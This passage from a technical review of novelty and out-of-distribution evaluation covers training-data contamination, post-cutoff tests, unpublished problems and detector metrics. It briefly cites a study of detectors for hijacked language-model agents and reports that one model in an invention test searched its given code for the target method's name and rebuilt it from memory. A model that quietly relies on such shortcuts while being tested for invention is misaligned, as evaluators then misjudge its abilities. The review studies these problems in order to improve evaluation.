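Pretraining can also make a style familiar. CLIP recognises objects in drawings and paintings much better than networks trained on ImageNet, and many researchers took this as evidence of OOD generalisation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how many such pictures, which it calls renditions, CLIP's training data contained.

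Researchers labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, an open web collection without near-duplicates, as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. With strict thresholds, at least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

An earlier study removed every image that closely resembled one in the usual OOD test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. In the running example, deleting all copies of the test cartoons would leave millions of other cartoons from which a model could learn the style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the copies "sample contamination" and the shared style "domain contamination".

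They also trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had accepted as natural. It did much worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's original success came from having trained on them. In a labelled test, about 5% of the images the classifier accepted were not natural. Any renditions left among the 57 million images would have helped CLIP, so the true gap may be larger.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses the same approach with more training mixes. Some leave out the test style completely, and others include it for only some of the classes. CLIP performed better on a held-out style when its training data included a variety of other styles. Retraining gives an evaluator full control over the reference dataset, but it is expensive and can't show what someone else's finished model was trained on.

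### LAION-C and the ageing of ImageNet-C

An evaluator who can't control the training data can try to make test images that the data is unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, did this for networks trained on ImageNet by adding blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation images. But web collections contain many blurred and compressed images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows whether a model can handle new kinds of damage or has trained on these.

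The six replacement distortions rarely occur naturally. They were chosen from a larger pool because they were hard enough for current models. Each comes in five strengths, with the strongest set so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than chance. The benchmark applies the distortions to pictures from 285 ImageNet classes, merged into 16 groups such as dog, boat and chair. With 273 pictures per group, this gives 131,040 distorted images.

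| Distortion | What it does | Best human | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Moves parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
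| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures | 35.7% | 53.4% |

To check that LAION-C's distortions were less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's, Li, Klein and colleagues compared model performance on the two benchmarks. Models did worse on LAION-C, but an image can be difficult without being novel, so this comparison has the same flaw as *OODBench*'s use of performance drops. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of image features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But the features came from a CLIP-trained network, and several of the tested models are also CLIP-trained, so this check is not fully independent of them.

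The design is better evidence, since few people have a reason to paste 1,200 patches of other pictures onto a photograph. This evidence is less certain for the Glitched distortion, which builds on a public tool for making glitch images, so milder versions are probably online. Searching LAION for the six new distortions as well would test the claim more directly.

Low scores could also mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To test this, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so most of the images still contain enough information. The experiment also shows that the benchmark would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it, which the researchers ask them not to do.

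For the human comparison, 19 students each viewed 600 distorted pictures in a darkened cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that participants could not get used to the test distortions. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy.

The best model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average participant and 55.2% for the best human observers. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% is an average of the best human score on each distortion. The best models clearly beat the best people on three distortions, roughly matched them on two, and did somewhat worse on Mosaic.

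This reversed the results of similar tests a few years earlier, in which people did far better than the best models. But the models and the people may have been solving slightly different problems. At full strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models use whatever background remains visible. The models and the people also tended to make different mistakes.

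LAION-C ranked 40 models differently from ImageNet-C. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, which means that about one pair of models in six switched order. But the evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new comes from comparing them with LAION, and not every tested model was trained on LAION. The two best models, both from the EVA family, were pretrained on other image collections, and the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro is secret. The distortions are probably new to those models, but the comparison with LAION can't confirm it.

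### Text written after the training cutoff

Evaluators can test a language model on events that happened after its training data ends, since that data can't include reports of them. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. The models also answer each question without supporting text, to measure how much they can answer from training alone.

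A recall test doesn't reliably show whether an event was in a model's training data, because a model may have read about a 2021 event and forgotten it, or may correctly guess the result of a 2026 election. If the evaluator called every question that a model gets wrong "new", the model's own answers would again define novelty. *FutureBench* uses dates to define the two groups and the recall test to measure what each model knows within them.

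A forecasting question can be an unfair test even if its answer became known after the model's training data ended. If a question opens in March, the training data ends in June, and the answer becomes known in August, the model may have read three months of relevant news. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore excludes a question for any model whose training cutoff falls after the question opened. Models did worse on questions that opened after their cutoff, so including the excluded questions would have overstated their forecasting ability.

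Cutoffs can also be vague or missing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data runs to September 2025 but its later training data runs to May 2026. A question from January 2026 therefore postdates the pretraining data but not the later training data. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined.

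Outsiders can try to estimate a missing cutoff by asking the model about dated events, as Shankar (2026) does for closed models in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*. But then the tested model's answers help decide which items are new, which breaks the independence requirement. If the model's weights are available to download, their release date is a safer limit, because the weights can't contain anything written later. The maker of a hosted model may update it without notice, so the evaluator should record the version and the test date.

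Frequent retraining leaves little time to test models on material from after their training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that the newest cutoffs are in mid-2026, so only a few months of later material exist. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, still found 454 rows of data released after Claude Fable 5.1's June 2026 cutoff and compared them with earlier rows from the same nine tasks. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% on older items and 77.8% on newer ones, but only three items were newer.

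Similar scores on items from before and after a training cutoff don't rule out memorisation. If memorisation adds 10 points to the scores on old items, and the new items are 10 points easier, the averages will be the same. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports success rates of 74.4% for GPT-4.1 on periods it might have read about and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. The periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of their topics, so the study draws no conclusion about memorisation.

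*InteractBench* (2026) splits a collection of programming problems by year and varies the dividing year to look for a sudden drop in scores on later problems. Six models showed no such drop. This makes it less likely that heavy memorisation of one period explains the scores, but memorisation spread evenly over many years would not produce a sudden drop either.

### Unpublished problems

Evaluators can also use questions whose answers nobody has published. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. They collected 50, most of which a leading expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without search.

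The problems had new answers but often used existing methods, because many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its conditions. For example, one problem adapts a calculation about black strings, a higher-dimensional relative of black holes, from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the original paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, so this small change was enough to distinguish copying a result from redoing the calculation.

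Web search had little effect, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Their test therefore measures whether a model can apply known methods to new calculations, as intended. It can't show whether a model would invent a new method.

A model may have seen problems that were never published. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that information leaked to a model's maker. Few people had read the private answers, and some contained mistakes. Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems, but the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones.

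All 50 problems are now public, and the solution to one of them appeared in a paper after the experiments. A model trained from late 2026 onwards may therefore have had the problems in its training data. An evaluator who wants to use a private test repeatedly must withhold some items, but sending those items to a hosted model reveals them to the company that runs it.

### Variants of known tasks

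With a supply of new problems, evaluators could replace the ones that leak. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a system called FormulaForest to build theoretical-physics problems. Of these, 63 require a model to derive a published result, and 43 change the theoretical conditions and require it to work out what follows. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems based on published results and, without reference material, between 19% and 74% of the changed ones.

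The changed problems separated the models much more clearly than the published ones did. This may be because some models had memorised the published results, but the new conditions could also have made the problems harder. Changing the conditions did not hurt every model, since the best score was higher on the changed problems. An evaluator could better distinguish between the two explanations by pairing each variant with its original and asking physicists to confirm that both are equally difficult.

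Variants can also become familiar to a model through training. Training on FormulaForest's output raised a Qwen model's accuracy on FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark, from 61% to 72%. If developers train a model on problems from the same generator used to test it, the next test problem will have new wording and a new answer, but the model will have practised on many like it. The problem then no longer tests a new type of change, just as an unpublished cartoon does not test a new style for a model trained on millions of cartoons.

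### Searching for overlap

When a developer publishes the training data, evaluators can search it for the test items. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives Olmo 3 as an example of a language model that allows this. A search for a question's exact wording finds copies but may miss a translation, a paraphrase or a worked example of the same method. Looser matching finds more of these but also flags texts that only share a topic. The evaluator therefore has to report which kinds of match the search could find.

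If the training data is secret, evaluators can only look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in public software projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding that models given only a bug's description named the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Differences between the projects could account for some of the gap, but the gap is hard to explain unless the models had already seen some of the benchmark's code.

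Failing to find signs that a model saw the test material in training is weaker evidence than finding them. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that generates research ideas, asked five models about ten papers each that had appeared since January 1, 2026, and no model recognised any of them. But a model that recognised a quarter of all such papers would still miss all ten about 6% of the time. As *IdeaScientist* acknowledges, a model could also have learned a paper's method without remembering its title.

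### Why novelty needs a date and a named corpus

A test item can stop being new while an evaluator is still working on the test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

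Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their newer training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score of the four by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments.

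The same task tested invention in Sol and Fable 5, but in Astra and Fable 5.1 it mostly tested whether they could carry out a known method. Astra's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is more inventive than Sol. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorisation, and a chart that listed only the four results would hide this.

Calling SDPO a novel method is thus incomplete without naming a model. SDPO was absent from the training data of Sol and Fable 5, but probably not from that of the two later models. Similarly, ImageNet-C will always be OOD relative to ImageNet's training set, but it is no longer a test of novelty for many current models because they train on a different corpus.

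A claim of novelty should name the corpus that was checked and the date of the check. For *TheoPhysEval*, the claim would be that no public solutions were known when the tests took place in 2026. This doesn't mean that the methods were new or that the problems will be new to later models. If a model can search the web during the test, the evaluator also has to record the date of the search, because the model could find solutions posted after its training ended.

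## Computing, comparing and reporting the results

The detector scores every input in the test set, and most papers summarize the scores with AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. Neither metric depends on how common novel inputs are, which makes test sets easier to compare, but users also need to know how many of the flagged inputs are actually novel.

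### False alarms when novelty is rare

Suppose an app receives 10,000 pictures, of which 9,900 show cats or dogs and 100 show frogs. Its detector, which has an FPR95 of 30%, flags 5% of the pets (495 pictures) and 70% of the frogs (70 pictures). Only 70 of the 565 flagged pictures, about 12%, are frogs. On a test set with equal numbers of pets and frogs, 93% of the pictures it flags would be frogs.

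If π is the share of novel inputs, d the share of them that the detector flags, and a the share of known inputs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

An evaluator can therefore measure d and a on a balanced test set and calculate the share of alarms that are real for any π. For half of them to be real at π = 1%, a detector that catches 70% of frogs could flag only 0.7% of pets. FPR95 doesn't show whether a detector can do this, because the metric fixes a at 5%.

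*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in computer security. When 2% of cases were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alarms for every true one. The mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the attack rate, because the detectors flagged some harmless cases more often than others. In the pet app, if 990 of the 9,900 pets are cartoons, and the detector flags 40% of those and 5% of the rest, false alarms rise from 495 to about 842 and only 8% of all alarms are real.

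*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve is particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so this area changes with π. A value measured on a test set that is half frogs is a poor guide to performance in an app where 1% of the pictures show frogs.

### One threshold for every test set

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which nobody can do after release. This happens whenever a paper treats OOD inputs as the positive class, because the threshold that catches 95% of frogs usually differs from the one that catches 95% of handwritten digits. If ID inputs are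 the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID data (here, the pets) and stays the same for every OOD dataset.

They tested ODIN, Liang and colleagues' proposed improvement on MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the reference. A threshold chosen for Tiny ImageNet alone gave error rates of about 4.7% on both known and novel images. They then chose a single threshold using CIFAR-100, which they left out of the final test. This threshold missed only 0.5% of the Tiny ImageNet images but flagged 19.6% of the known ones as novel, about four times the false-alarm rate of the threshold chosen for Tiny ImageNet.

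AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores are. If every pet scores above 0.501 and every frog below 0.499, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a slight drift in the scores would ruin the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more novel. This works out to

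AUTC = (1 + average score of known inputs − average score of novel inputs) / 2

A lower AUTC is better, but this average can favour a detector that makes more mistakes. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%). But when both were set to flag 5% of known images as novel, SNGP missed 14.1% of the novel images and ODIN missed 4.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC, and they advise also reporting errors at a fixed threshold. Those errors are usually more useful than AUTC.

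Detection speed can matter too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors that monitor an agent while it acts, found that a detector could separate normal from abnormal moments well and still be slow to raise an alarm.

### Leakage through tuning

Most detectors have settings, such as how many neighbouring images to compare or which features to keep. If an evaluator chooses these settings on the test frogs, the reported score will be too high.

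Part of the gain from picking the best setting is luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 settings of a useless detector on 100 pets and 100 frogs. The AUROCs will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 50 independent results will average about 0.59. A larger test set reduces this effect, but the chosen setting may still work on frogs and fail on other animals.

Tests of out-of-distribution detectors with only two datasets gave overly optimistic results, because a detector could learn what was peculiar to one set of outliers. As an early remedy, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, chose each detector's settings using one outlier dataset and tested it on another, rotating through 308 combinations of datasets per method.

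The choice of tuning data can affect results even when that data is separate from the test data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that changing the tuning set could change the ranking of detectors. Their nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet-1K had an AUROC of 63.8% on iNaturalist when they tuned it on images of random noise, and 86.0% when they tuned it on held-out ImageNet classes.

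To tune on held-out classes, researchers remove some classes at random, train a copy of the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as unseen. They repeat this with other random sets of classes, pick the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network. This needs no outside images but requires training many networks.

Training on outliers can leak information in the same way. If a developer trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on frogs and then tests it on other frogs, the test measures ordinary classification. Using different class names in training and testing may not prevent this, since a detector trained with toads as outliers would easily flag frogs.

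A sound split therefore needs separate known images for training, tuning and testing, and a separate group of unseen classes for each stage that uses them. For the pet classifier, a developer could use furniture as training outliers, horses for tuning and frogs for the final test. The evaluator sets the threshold using the pet images reserved for tuning and does not change it for the final test.

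A different leak can make a detector look worse than it is. In a test with scanned documents, Balachandran used memos as the OOD class, although the network had been trained on memos and the detector's reference data still included them. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

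Balachandran suggests suspecting a leak when a classifier with access to the OOD labels separates the classes almost perfectly but every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65. In a controlled test, this rule detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean settings. It also flagged CIFAR-10 images tested against CIFAR-100, a hard pair with no such leak, so an evaluator should check the training data before attributing the result to a leak.

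### OpenOOD and its revision

By 2022, results in OOD detection were hard to compare. According to *OpenOOD*, some papers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, image preprocessing varied, and scores on some benchmarks already exceeded 99%. The project put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks, covering anomaly detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection. Its main weakness was running each method only once.

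Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023, with more ImageNet tests and three training runs per method on the smaller datasets. They had looked at over 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test sets. Their standard benchmarks are:

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
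| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, while NINCO has 5,879 images. Zhang and colleagues average the results across the two datasets, so both count equally. If they pooled the images instead, SSB-hard would make up 89% of the near-OOD test.

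The tuning and test classes don't overlap, but the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the test sets, which may give some detectors an advantage. When Mondal and colleagues tuned on held-out ImageNet-1K classes instead, three detectors with one setting each lost at most about one point of far-OOD AUROC. A detector with three settings lost 3.0 points, and one with seven lost 3.4. The detectors with more settings may need better tuning data, or they may have adapted to the style of OpenImage-O.

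Version 1.5 also corrected an overlap between the outlier classes used in training and those in the test. The original used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, including some pictures of known classes. Outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 76.4% in the original and 94.8% in version 1.5. The original concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, but Zhang and colleagues found that such data helped mainly when the test outliers resembled the training outliers.

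Like MSP, other detectors did worse when Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted images of known classes to the set that a detector should accept. In this "full-spectrum" test, most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. MOS, which groups classes into broader categories, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%, but it had started below MSP.

No method was best on every benchmark. ASH had the best far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K among methods applied to an ordinary trained network, but reached only 78.5% on CIFAR-10, where MSP had 90.7%. The nearest-neighbour detector did well on CIFAR-10 but worse than MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Training on altered images often helped, and combining one such method, AugMix, with ASH gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%.

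Some of these findings are now mainly of historical interest, such as Zhang and colleagues' finding that vision transformers had no clear advantage over ResNets. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues reported that the best AUROC on SSB-hard was 78.3% for a ResNet-50 and 92.7% for EVA02-L, a large transformer. EVA02-L also had much broader training, so its architecture may not explain its higher AUROC.

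The ranking of detectors can also change with the network. On the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, the energy score beat MSP by about 4 points of AUROC when Zhang and colleagues tested both with a ResNet-50. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) used the same sets with another network and reported an AUROC of 52.6% for the energy score and 82.3% for MSP.

### The July 2026 portability audit

A developer who picks the method that scores best on ImageNet assumes that it will also do well on other data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested this assumption with 17 reference datasets, three image-text models and seven detectors. An image-text model such as CLIP can classify a picture from class names alone, by measuring how similar the picture is to phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

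These similarities are the logits for MSP, the maximum logit (MaxLogit) and the energy score (Energy). MCM is MSP with a setting that makes the probabilities more even, and GL-MCM adds a similar score for parts of the image. The other two detectors are Mahalanobis distance and NegLabel, which compares the known class names with thousands of other words from WordNet.

The main audit ran all seven on CLIP. For most reference datasets, the novel images came from the five ImageNet test sets in OpenOOD v1.5, while CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST kept their own test sets. The table gives FPR95 in percent for nine of the 17 datasets:

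| Reference dataset | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Oxford Pets | 34 | 0 | 22 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
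| Infograph (infographics) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
| MNIST | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 15 | 70 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 36 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

The mean and worst rows leave out a dataset of textures, because some of the novel images came from the same collection. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis distance had the best mean but accepted 96% of novel images on ImageNet-1K. In a separate comparison of five detectors on CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, the best detector depended on the model in 7 of 13 settings.

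De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals with two quantities. If s_c is a picture's similarity to class c, then

level = max_c s_c
sharpness = max_c s_c − mean_c s_c

Suppose one picture has similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", and another has 0.20 and 0.10. The pictures have the same sharpness, 0.05, but different levels. MCM gives them the same score, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. MaxLogit scores the first picture higher. A third picture with 0.30 for both classes gets the same MaxLogit score as the first but a lower MCM score.

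With K classes and a high softmax temperature T, the setting that evens out the probabilities, MCM is approximately

1/K + sharpness/(K·T)

MCM measures sharpness and discards level. On the bird dataset, novel pictures match every bird name weakly, so level separates them well. FPR95 is 2% for MaxLogit and 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1K, a known picture usually matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the rest, which favours MCM. CLIP matches satellite images and line drawings poorly to any class name, so sharpness helps little and MCM accepts almost every novel image.

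A benchmark can also favour one detector over another partly because of how many classes it lists. When De la Jara and colleagues added more ImageNet class names without changing the novel images, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM.

NegLabel has a different weakness. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1K but raised it by 6.8 on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. It picks its extra words separately for each reference dataset, but about 90% of them were the same as for ImageNet. Those words describe many of the things in ImageNet's novel pictures, but apparently far fewer of the things that might be mistaken for a handwritten digit.

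De la Jara and colleagues also built a detector that rejects a picture if its original score, level or sharpness is unusually low compared with known images. On five benchmark tasks with CLIP, this reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. When they replaced level and sharpness with random noise, the average rose to 54.1%, so the improvement depends on the added information and not just the stricter rule. But they had developed the method on smaller versions of the same five tasks. On the other two models, the detector did worse than MCM in 5 of 10 cases.

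The audit's most striking result needs some caution because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every novel image that might belong to a known class, and such ID contamination can raise FPR95. The datasets of drawings and infographics also mix a change of class with a change of style. On the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST datasets, which have their own OpenOOD test sets, five of the seven detectors still exceeded 80% on at least one dataset. The other two, MaxLogit and GL-MCM, peaked at 75% and 68%. The detectors' rankings also reversed among these datasets, so contamination in the others can't explain the main finding.

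### Uncertainty and the worst case

Readers need the result on each test set as well as the average, because averages can hide large differences even with one reference dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), MSP's AUROC averaged 86.1% over the five ImageNet test sets, but was 76.9% on SSB-hard and 94.0% on iNaturalist.

They also need to know how much each result could vary. If the detector accepts 30 of 100 test frogs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, not counting uncertainty in the threshold. The standard error is about 1.9 points for the 65.0% that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured on 655 images. To compare two detectors, an evaluator can resample the same images for both and count how often their ranking changes. Results also vary when the model is retrained. Across three runs in OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 1.85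 points for ODIN and 0.25 for MSP.

De la Jara and colleagues also recommend reporting a detector's result on its worst dataset. Adding datasets can worsen this result but never improve it, so a detector tested on 17 datasets may look less reliable than one tested on three. The evaluator should use the same datasets for every detector and choose them before seeing any scores.

A report on a novelty test should state:

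- The reference dataset, including any pretraining data that the claim covers and the date of the check.
- The kind of shift, and whether the detector should accept known classes in a new style.
- How the evaluator decided which inputs were novel, and who checked the labels.
- Any model that helped select the test items, and its relation to the models under test.
- The data used for training outliers, tuning and setting the threshold.
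- The result on each test set with its uncertainty, the class treated as positive, and the share of real alarms at a realistic rate of novelty.
- The worst result, and the full list of conditions it comes from.
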